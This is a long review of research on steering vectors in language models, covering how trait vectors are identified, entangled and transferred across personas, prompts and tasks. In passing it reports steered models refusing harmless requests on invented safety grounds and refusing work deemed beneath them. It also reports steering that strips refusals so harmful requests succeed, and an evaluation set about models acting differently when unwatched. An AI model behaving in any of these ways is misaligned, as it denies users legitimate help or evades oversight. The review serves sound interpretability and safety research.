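Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors can have the same effect. They argue that researchers therefore can't conclude that a vector is "the honesty direction" just because adding it makes a model more honest, as they often do.

Their proof treats small pushes as approximately linear. Let o(x) be the model's scores for possible next words given a prompt x, and let J(x) be the matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. Steering then gives

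$$o_{\text{steered}}(x) \approx o(x) + \alpha J(x)v$$

If some other vector u has no effect on the scores, so that J(x)u = 0, then

$$J(x)(v + u) = J(x)v + J(x)u = J(x)v$$

and v + u steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of u works as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors. For example, if later layers read only the first of two numbers, then (3, −1) and (3, 50) are equivalent, although they point in very different directions.

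Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including truthfulness and politeness. They added random perpendicular directions to each vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. Trait scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they count a difference as negligible. They also compared the usual difference-of-means vector with one along the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet trait scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

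The experiments are weaker than the proof, because similar trait scores do not mean identical outputs. Adding a perpendicular direction as long as the steering vector changed Qwen's next-word scores for formality by 40.9 units, nearly as much as the 43.7 units from steering. The text may have been equally formal, but the model's outputs were different. In a further test, the gap for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, which is possible, but truthfulness is the trait closest to honesty.

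The proof has a gap that matters for transfer, because J(x) depends on the prompt. A vector component that has no effect when the prompt is about a code review may have one when it is about a birthday party, so two vectors that look equivalent in testing could have different effects in a new context. Venkatesh and Kurapath found no dramatic divergence when they changed the topic or genre, though they tried only a few such changes.

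Steering can still be useful. Venkatesh and Kurapath write, "The limitation is representational, not functional." A vector that raises honesty scores can be used for that purpose on prompts like the ones tested. To claim that the vector is the model's own representation of honesty, a researcher needs further evidence, such as showing that the model's activations move along it when the model is honest without steering. In support of this distinction, Braun found that vectors for the same behaviour, computed from different prompt formats, had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

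### Traits that move together

Steering with a vector for one trait often changes other traits too. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this on three models with two to eight billion parameters. They used five steering methods to remove refusals or to reduce hallucination or bias, then used 18 datasets to test for changes in other behaviors.

Average changes in reasoning were below 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most affected, worsening by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Reducing hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. On average, social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed by more than 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% for the other two models. Two of the methods work by removing a direction from the activations,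 so not all of the side effects come from adding a vector.

Siu and colleagues left out steering toward refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, an extreme case of steering having the same effect in every context.

The general-trait view would predict some of these side effects. Honest people flatter less, so an honesty vector that reduces flattery may be working properly. But making up fewer facts should not move one model's politics to the left and another's to the right. Those shifts look more like an accident of how each model arranges its features. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions, so that one push disturbs several features.

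Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found even stronger links between the Big Five personality traits. They steered each trait up and down and had a judge model rate all five from 1 to 5. For Llama-3-8B, the table gives each trait's rating when steering up minus its rating when steering down.

| Trait steered | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | The same, with vectors made perpendicular |
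|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

Steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Bhandari and colleagues think the vectors move the model along a broad social axis, from something like anxious and closed to warm and outgoing. The judge may have added to the effect by rating any pleasant answer highly on every desirable trait.

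When they removed all geometric overlap between the five vectors (last column), the side effects mostly remained and the text became less fluent. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports, by contrast, that Big Five vectors were nearly perpendicular from the start and that traits from an ad hoc list overlapped more. But there too, removing the overlap barely changed behaviour. Vectors that are separate at the steered layer can still have mixed effects, because later layers combine them with other activations. This counts against a simple version of the same-push view, in which the vector passes through the network unaltered. It also gives little support to the general-trait view, because the later layers don't produce a clean change in one trait.

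### Would better examples help?

Defenders of the general-trait view can answer that many of these vectors were badly made. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) supports this with an experiment on ten concepts from AxBench. When about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, a method based on average activations produced vectors that pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The method's steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 when the examples had a natural mix of topics. Removing the topic direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583.

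One kind of contamination was therefore serious, but it could be corrected using topic labels. A second method recovered most of the loss (0.543) without them. Because AxBench can reward literal transfer, the experiment shows that cleaner vectors make the model express the concept more strongly, not that the model expresses it where it fits.

Using more examples only partly solves this problem. Averaging removes the wording and content specific to a single pair, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats as noise, but it doesn't remove a difference that runs through the whole set. Five thousand confessions about coding mistakes would confound honesty with disclosure as much as fifty would. The researcher has to separate the two deliberately, as with the examples of tactful honesty. Yuan and Vlachos similarly suggest balancing the labels across successes and failures in their case.

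Braun is more pessimistic and concludes that better training data cannot resolve the unreliability, since none of seven prompt formats did clearly better than the others. But the formats all used the same questions and differed only in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether choosing better cases would help.

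Even perfect examples would not fully solve the problem. In the toy case, the vector represented only refusal, and it still raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.8% to 27%. Better data can improve the vector, but the plain formula would still add it to every request. To avoid over-refusals, either later layers would have to respond to the vector only where refusal is warranted, or what the steering method adds would have to depend on the request.

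## The view that a trait is represented differently under each persona

The two previous views both treat an honesty vector as representing the same thing in every conversation, but they differ on how the later layers use it. In the persona view, the vector's meaning can change with the character the model is playing. For example, an assertive customer-service assistant tells you plainly that the refund deadline has passed, while an assertive drill sergeant shouts. A model might represent these two kinds of assertiveness separately, with no single direction that covers both.

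Researchers usually compute trait vectors from the Assistant, the model's default character. If the model represents a sergeant persona's assertiveness along a different direction, the Assistant's vector should have less effect on the sergeant. But the persona could matter even if the direction is the same. The phrase "what I want" has one meaning but refers to different things depending on who says it. A vector that worked like this would have as strong an effect under the sergeant as under the Assistant, but would lead to different behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin think recent results favour this account over one in which the model forms its own judgements and the persona only filters how it expresses them.

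### Trait vectors from other personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from a workshop at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tests the persona view directly by re-extracting trait vectors while a prompt has the model play different personas. It finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends materially on the active persona, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas. These differences also correspond to differences in how the model behaves under steering and in how well probes (formulas that read a trait off the activations) work. The paper concludes that vectors and probes may degrade as a model moves away from its standard assistant persona.

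The characters' assertiveness vectors could differ even if the model had one internal setting for assertiveness that each character expressed in its own way. The sergeant, for example, shouts only in his assertive answers, so his vector includes the shouting along with the assertiveness.

Suppose activations have three numbers, which stand for assertiveness, firm but polite wording, and shouting. The Assistant's vector is (1, 2, 0) and the sergeant's is (1, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is only 0.2, but either vector would make either character more assertive. The Assistant's vector might also make the sergeant oddly polite.

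Steering vectors can transfer well despite low similarity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used text about a third-person character called Alex to compute vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, before it had any training as an assistant. Steering with these vectors still shifted the finished assistant toward the traits. Even the earliest usable vectors transferred effectively, though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was about 0.3.

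Models seem to represent a trait differently depending on whose it is. *i and thou turning the mirror on the machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared persona vectors for the model and for the user, computed from identical content. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, and both were stable enough across samples that noise is an unlikely explanation. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Anthropic's emotion study also found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. The representations for the present speaker overlapped with those from third-person stories. This may be why Alex's traits carried over to the Assistant, since in both cases the vector describes whoever the model is currently voicing.

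### A preference vector under seven personas

The best evidence for a shared direction comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. The researchers repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks and let it choose which one to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the task wins. They then fitted a linear probe to predict utility from the activation x at the end of the prompt:

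$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

The list of weights w is the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities.

That probe was trained on the Assistant alone. The researchers then prompted the model to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and a sadist called Damien Kross. Kross's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so if the probe tracked only what the Assistant would like, its predictions should have correlated slightly negatively with his preferences. Instead, they had a weak positive correlation of +0.24.

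In another test, the researchers inserted a completed answer as the model's own response and read the probe at the end of it. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones on average under the Assistant, but harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher under Kross. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed under the evil persona but did not reverse.

Steering worked under all six personas. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As the vector's strength rose from −0.06 to +0.06 times the length of a typical activation, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could make even Kross choose helpful tasks, so the vector wasn't just making the model follow its persona prompt more closely. However, a vector that merely marked a stretch of text as "the one to pick" would also work under every persona, without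 representing anything the persona values.

Open-ended answers are more informative because the model has no option to mark. At a steering strength of 0.03, a judge's rating of Kross's evilness rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The same vector changed the Assistant in other ways. With strong positive steering, the Assistant refused work it considered beneath it, and with strong negative steering, it refused harmless requests on invented safety grounds.

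This looks like one direction whose meaning depends on the persona, but part of the rise in evilness may simply come from the vector making the model more willing to play Kross, rather than making Kross more evil. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play Kross and praised empathy. With steering, it spoke as Kross and praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". The vector also weakens refusals under the Assistant persona, where 45% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 95% under Kross at the same steering strength.

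The result also has limits outside Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering Qwen-3.5-122B barely changed its choices, although the probe predicted them very well. This is weak evidence about personas, because the vector also failed on the Assistant. More relevant evidence comes from a version of Qwen that the researchers trained, rather than prompted, to be a sadist. Probes transferred between it and the default model with correlations of only −0.10 and +0.05. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the default model's probe did transfer to characters the model was trained to play. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their personas more separate.

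The workshop abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas". The full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the evidence better.

### When a role reverses a vector's effect

A vector can reverse under a new persona, which is worse than weakening. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions, then replayed a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

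After this conversation, false answers about chakras lay further toward the "factual" end of the direction than true ones did. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero but was still 95% on general questions. In a scripted argument over whether language models are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, so playing a part seems to matter more than reading fiction.

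For the steering test, Lampinen and colleagues used a related direction, taken from the token just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions in an empty conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the role-play. The direction kept its usual effect after a long conversation about consciousness, so a role can reverse a vector's effect, but not every role does. Two conversations are too few to say how common reversals are.

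The reversal is evidence against the simplest form of the same-push view, because a constant shift in log-odds can't change sign. It is also hard to reconcile with the general-trait view, under which the vector should keep its meaning while the behaviour adapts. If honesty vectors can behave like this one, a vector that makes the Assistant more truthful could make the same model less truthful when it plays a role.

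### The Assistant Axis

If a vector's effect depends on the persona, it helps to know how personas differ inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model filtered out answers that did not express the role, and the role's vector is the average activation over the rest.

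Lu and colleagues looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation. The leading one was very similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the Assistant close to the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by a subtraction:

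$$a = \text{mean}(h_{\text{Assistant}}) - \text{mean}(\text{role vectors})$$

The first term is the default model's average activation on the same questions, and the second covers the roles that the model fully played. In each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading direction.

Lu and colleagues tested steering away from the Assistant with 50 roles fairly close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually took on these roles while still describing themselves as AI. When asked its name in the role of debugger, unsteered Qwen answered that it was Qwen. With some steering away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it wrote, "I pray to the god of the code". Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, whatever role the prompt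 had given them.

Without steering, prompts that assigned models harmful roles got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering toward the Assistant made such answers significantly less frequent. The steered models usually still answered, but harmlessly. When assigned the role of an eco-extremist, for instance, a steered model suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

A trait vector can overlap with this axis. In Qwen, the vector for "transparent" pointed toward the Assistant end, while the vector for "dramatic" pointed toward the other end. Steering toward transparency may therefore also make the model more like the Assistant, and a researcher who sees more candid answers can't tell how much each change contributed. Overlap might also explain why some vectors, such as the one for paltering, produced theatrical text in new contexts, although the salesman prompt used for the paltering vector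 is a simpler explanation in that case.

The persona can also change without a role-play prompt. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. (Lu and colleagues limit the drift by keeping activations within a range on the axis.) A vector tested on coding questions may therefore steer a different character when a distressed user writes in. Position on the axis doesn't identify that character, since angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

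### What personas share

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with four characters in the small model Gemma-3-4B: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into many simpler features.

Among the features kept for analysis, 24 were common to the Assistant and all four characters at an early layer, but only 9 were at a later one. Features for tone and subject matter distinguished the characters most. These features still worked when added to the Assistant. At least 94% of the tone features had a consistent effect at every layer tested, and 71% of the subject features did at the latest layer. The characters also kept some of the Assistant's habits. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in over 99% of samples for every character,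 including the dog. The main reason for caution is model size, since Lampinen and colleagues found little reversal in Gemma's 4B version and much more in the larger ones.

These results, and the apparent clash between persona-specific trait vectors and a widely usable preference vector, make sense if each persona's vector is the sum of a shared part s and a part of its own:

$$v_p = s + d_p$$

The preference study supports this view. It fitted a separate probe for each of seven personas, and the probe vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. Yet every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest. The predictions still leaned toward the persona the probe was trained on. Among the six prompted characters, they had an average correlation of 0.67 with that persona's preferences and 0.43 with those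 of the persona they were meant to predict. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71, as we'd expect if mixing personas averages out the persona-specific terms d_p.

A shared component doesn't explain the chakra reversal, because the vector was the same before and after the role-play. The later layers must have used it differently. The evidence therefore favours the view that prompted personas partly share directions but use them differently. I put less weight on this for traits than for preferences.

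Every character prefers some things to others, so a direction for "good by my own standards" is useful whichever character is speaking. There may be no equally general direction for assertiveness.

### The persona-by-persona test

Testing only the Assistant's vector can't settle the question. If it works less well on a con man, the vector may be wrong for that persona, or con men may be hard to make honest with any vector. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to compute a vector under each persona and apply each one to every persona. In this invented example, the numbers are increases in an honesty score:

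| Vector computed from | Shared direction: effect on Assistant | Shared direction: effect on con man | Separate directions: effect on Assistant | Separate directions: effect on con man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Con man | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Only the con man's row differs between the two cases. A simple summary is the vectors' average effect on their own persona minus their average effect on the other. This difference is 20 − 20 = 0 for a shared direction and 30 − 10 = 20 for separate ones.

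Personas could share a direction and use it differently, so the test should measure the manner of each answer as well as the size of the effect. Judges should rate the manner without knowing which vector produced the answer. If the con man admits the fault in his own patter, the persona has shaped how the trait appears. If he starts to sound like customer service, the vector has carried over the Assistant's wording, which is literal transfer.

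The researcher should scale all the vectors to the same length and compute two for each persona, from separate sets of prompts, to show how much they differ by chance. Refusals to play the role should be counted separately, given what happened with Kross. It would also help to steer with the average of all the personas' vectors, and then with each vector minus that average. If the average produces most of the effect under every persona, steering depends mainly on what the vectors have in common.

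*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories and found that the Assistant picked up traits mostly from helpful, polite characters, but that sarcastic characters influenced it more when a prompt made it sarcastic. If steering works similarly, vectors should transfer best between similar personas. A matrix of only similar personas would then make directions look more shared than they are, which is a reason to include personas with varying degrees of similarity.

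The preference study tested how well probes from seven personas predict preferences under each of the seven, but it steered only with the Assistant's probe. Steering with one probe isn't enough, because the probes differed in how well they transferred when used for prediction. The contrarian's probe transferred best to other personas despite being the worst at predicting its own preferences, and the slacker's showed the reverse pattern. The steering results also depend on steering strength. When the researchers steered both tasks, choices came close to 0% or 100% under every persona, which leaves little room to see differences between personas. When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, the chance of choosing it levelled off at about 50% under the Assistant but rose above 70% under Kross.

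## Whether a vector still works when the prompt or the task changes

Most changes of context in everyday use are smaller than a switch to a new persona. For example, an operator rewrites the system prompt, or a user wants an email instead of an answer. A researcher has to find out whether the vector has any effect in such a context before asking whether the steered trait fits it.

On the general-trait view, a vector's effect should carry over to any task in which the trait can show. On the same-push view, whether it carries over depends on what the vector pushes the model toward. For example, a vector that only makes the answer "(A)" more likely has no useful effect on an email. On the persona view, the effect should weaken as the prompt moves the model away from the character that supplied the examples.

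### Steerability as a slope

Most later work on this question builds on *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024). They tested 40 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using a set of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour. In the set for "believes it is not being watched by humans", one question asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better in secret. The options are "Yes" and "No", labelled A and B in random order.

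For each question, the researchers measured the same difference in scores between the two answers that Braun later used. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line:

$$m(\alpha) \approx m_0 + s\,\alpha$$

Here m is the difference in scores, m₀ is its fitted value without steering, and the slope s is the steerability. If the difference is −3 at a strength of −1.5, 0 without steering and 3 at a strength of 1.5, the slope is 2. Each unit of strength then adds 2 to the log-odds of the behaviour, enough to raise a 50% chance to 88%. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of its intended effect.

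As in Braun's tests, slopes varied widely even on questions similar to the training questions, and in several datasets nearly half were negative. The slopes for the preference for immediate rewards formed two separate clusters, so the average describes neither well.

Tan and colleagues changed the context by adding one sentence, either as the system prompt or before the question. For the dataset about being watched, the sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or the opposite. In some tests, they took a vector from plain questions and applied it to questions with an added sentence. In others, they took the vector from questions whose system prompt encouraged the behaviour and applied it to questions with a sentence discouraging the behaviour, or the reverse.

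Behaviours that were easy to steer on familiar prompts were mostly easy to steer on changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A rank correlation only shows whether the behaviours kept their order, so it would be perfect even if every slope had fallen by half. The slopes did tend to be lower on changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. The change was also mild, because the questions and the answer format stayed the same.

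### Steering where the model behaves differently

A low slope in a new setting has two possible explanations. The vector may have lost its effect in the move, or the behaviour may be hard to steer there with any vector. Tan and colleagues separate these by computing a second vector in the new setting and dividing one slope by the other:

$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{\text{slope of the old vector in the new setting}}{\text{slope of the new setting's own vector}}$$

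A value of 1 means that the borrowed vector works as well as the local one, even if neither works very well.

A vector computed in one setting tended to work better in another when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both. The relationship was modest, with a correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The more the model's behaviour differed between two settings, the less similar the directions of their vectors were, and this correlation was stronger (−0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen).

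One sentence in a prompt can therefore change the direction that a researcher extracts. This fits the persona view, since "you believe you are being watched" briefly describes a character. But the weaker correlations for relative steerability suggest that vectors with different directions often still have similar effects, as they did in the experiments with personas.

This tendency is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a model. Suppose a model is candid in ordinary conversations but evasive when its system prompt tells it to protect the company. An honesty vector computed from ordinary conversations is most needed under that system prompt, but it is likely to be weaker there because the model's behaviour differs most from the setting that produced the vector. A researcher could compute a new vector under the company's prompt, but that only helps with problems that someone has already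 found.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a related pattern for vectors that represent small tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense. Across six models, accuracy with steering correlated with accuracy without it at 0.72 to 0.87. The paper concludes that these vectors redirect abilities the model already has. Part of the correlation is expected anyway, because steering starts from the unsteered accuracy. The result also concerns what a model is able to do, whereas an evasive model can usually answer honestly but doesn't.

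### From multiple choice to free text

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that vectors did much worse when the format of the questions changed. They computed vectors for behaviours such as openness and power-seeking from multiple-choice questions. On new questions of the same kind, moderate steering worked in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They then wrote 540 questions that resemble real use, covering nine behaviours. Half offered a choice between two options in ordinary prose, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis.

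The vectors made no obvious difference on either half. At most, there was a faint upward trend at low strengths. This conclusion rests mainly on averages over the nine behaviours, so one or two vectors may have transferred without changing the averages much.

The researchers computed the vectors from activations at the letter of the chosen answer, "(A)" or "(B)". This may explain the failure, because the vectors may have represented something about picking an option that matters little in prose. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A vector computed from one pair of plain descriptions, such as maximising control and deferring to humans, had little effect on multiple-choice questions, although it moved the 70B model slightly in the intended direction.

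More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, since Hao and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around 100. But the blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that one example can be enough to affect refusal or made-up information across many inputs. Its method adjusts the vector until the model produces a chosen response, instead of subtracting averages. The technique for building a vector can evidently matter more than the number of examples.

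Steering can also work on free text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) successfully steered the topic, sentiment and readability of free-form summaries, but not their toxicity. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally agreed with open-ended ones. Hao and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a warning about vectors from multiple-choice data, which researchers should test on prose before using them there.

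There may also be a trade-off between how strong a vector's effect is and how well it transfers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared two kinds of vector, built from different attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). The researchers computed each kind from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions, then tested them all on open-ended English prompts. "Concept vectors" had smaller effects than "function vectors", but their effects depended less on the format of the questions used to compute them. A researcher who picks the vector that works best on familiar questions could therefore end up with the one that transfers less well.

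### Writing traits in summaries and emails

Switching from one free-text task to another avoids the problem of answer letters. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) did this in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, using 36 vectors for writing traits, such as a formal tone or rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They derived the vectors from answers to short questions, like what makes a good cup of coffee, and tuned the layer and strength on similar questions. They then applied the vectors to PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit a particular user's taste.

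Many traits were much stronger or weaker than in the short answers. In both models, second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger. Summaries lost more traits than emails did. Subbiah and colleagues suggest this is because summaries are usually impersonal, which makes a strong style less natural in them.

The size of these changes is hard to judge. Subbiah and colleagues chart a gap for each trait, but GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The gaps also compare steered text in one task with steered text in another, without subtracting the scores of unsteered text. PLUME tests tweet style on summaries of forum posts, which may resemble tweets anyway. Tweet style was also one of the ten weakest traits in the short answers, so its score had plenty of room to rise.

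A steered trait may also fade on a new task because the model is adapting to it. PLUME tests headers on summaries of forum posts too, and a summary of a few sentences has little use for headers, so a model that leaves them out may be fitting the trait to the task. PLUME gives this a lower score because its imaginary user wants headers, which is reasonable for a benchmark of personal taste. For a trait like honesty, a lower score could mean that the vector stopped working or that the new task called for less disclosure, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

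Users also tend to want several traits at once. On the short questions, adding a second vector lowered the traits' average scores by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four vectors on the PLUME tasks, most methods left no sign of the traits.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint in the prompt, a trait close to honesty. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion and an insider tip that would be unethical to use. They measured the effect of steering as the share of answers that mention the hint with steering minus the share without steering.

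The researchers applied vectors from each setting to every other setting and arranged the results in a transfer matrix. Rows show where a vector came from, and columns show where the researchers tested it. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Vector computed on | Tested on quiz A | Tested on quiz B | Tested on quiz C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz A | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Quiz B | 24 | 11 | 1 |
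| Quiz C | 25 | 9 | 0 |

The numbers barely change down a column of the matrix, so the effect depends on the quiz used for testing, not on the one that supplied the vector. The diagonal from top left to bottom right (26, 11, 0) shows each vector on its own quiz. If vectors worked only on their own quizzes, the diagonal would be high and everything else would be near zero.

Quiz C's own vector has no effect on quiz C, so the zeros in the last column don't show that the other vectors failed to transfer. Quiz C's vector does work well on quiz A, so a researcher who tested it only on quiz C would have wrongly discarded it.

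The real results followed this pattern. When a vector was tested outside the setting it came from, its effect correlated strongly with the effect of the test setting's own vector (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets). It correlated only weakly with the vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). The high figures are inflated because the researchers measured both effects on the same questions. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to about 0.41 and 0.75, but smaller samples also add noise. After a correction for that noise, both were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for hints was imprecise.

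Steering had a clear effect only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor hint, it increased mentions by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In Gemma-3 4B, the effect was close to zero on all three datasets, so that model provides no evidence about transfer. The results for Qwen-3.5 9B partly resembled those for quiz C. Vectors from MMLU and the puzzles increased mentions on GPQA but not on their own datasets.

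How the vector was built mattered little here. On MMLU, four methods gave effects of 24 to 28 points in Gemma-3 12B. One of them optimised the vector to make the model decide to consider the hints in a problem, without naming any particular hint. The vectors transferred much more broadly than Subbiah and colleagues found, but the settings were also more alike. Every test was a multiple-choice question with written reasoning and a misleading hint, and only the subject or the hint changed. A single judge model did all the scoring, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check its scores against human ratings.

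### Which traits have room to move

A vector can also appear to have no effect because the model already shows the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and at the highest steering strength. The researchers then sorted the traits into three groups:

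- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points.
- Steerable traits scored below 70 and gained at least 10.
- Intractable traits scored below 70 and gained no more than 10, or the model would not write the examples needed for a vector.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | Qwen3-8B: average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: average gain |
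|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General style and personality | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 21.4 | 7, 7, 4 | 11.3 |
| Talking to patients | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 18.4 | 10, 6, 1 | 11.6 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 8.1 | 1, 7, 0 | 3.7 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 3.8 | 0, 9, 0 | 2.4 |

(The first row leaves out evil for gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write evil examples.)

All nine agent traits, including "ethical" and "collaborative", were natural in both models. Exaggeration rose the most, by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Rudeness and made-up facts also rose by about 40 points in Qwen3-8B, while respectfulness with children fell by 2.

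Much of this happens because a trait that scores 90 out of 100 before steering can gain at most 10 points, however good the vector is. Zeng and colleagues could put 92.5% of traits in the right group for Qwen3-8B, and 88.5% for gpt-oss-20b, using only the unsteered score and whether the model would write the examples. Limited room doesn't explain why steering gpt-oss-20b toward humour lowered its humour score by 27 points.

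A small gain for "ethical" reflects the questions more than the vector, because the models already answered most of them ethically and the vector had little to change. To find out whether the vector has any effect, a researcher would need cases in which the model behaves unethically without steering. Steering seems powerful in demonstrations with exaggeration or flattery because a well-trained assistant shows little of either, so we can learn little from those demonstrations about traits the assistant already has.

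Intractable traits can sometimes still be steered. Zeng and colleagues took an evil vector from a modified version of gpt-oss-20b that would write evil examples, and added it to the original model. At the best setting, the average evil score rose to 62, though some answers still ended in refusal after the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content. This is a kind of transfer, because the vector worked in a model other than its source. The rest of the audit tested each vector only in its own domain, so it shows which traits can be steered but not whether the vectors work in other domains.

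### Wide reach and literal transfer

Some of the widest recorded transfer comes from vectors that steer a model towards a particular language. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another raised a model's score on multilingual maths problems from 73.6 to 77.0, while vectors from the maths problems themselves raised it to 76.5. A language vector only needs to work across tasks, because French is the right language for a French user whatever the task. An honesty vector also needs to adapt to context, because one that made a model disclose more in every task would spoil a surprise birthday party.

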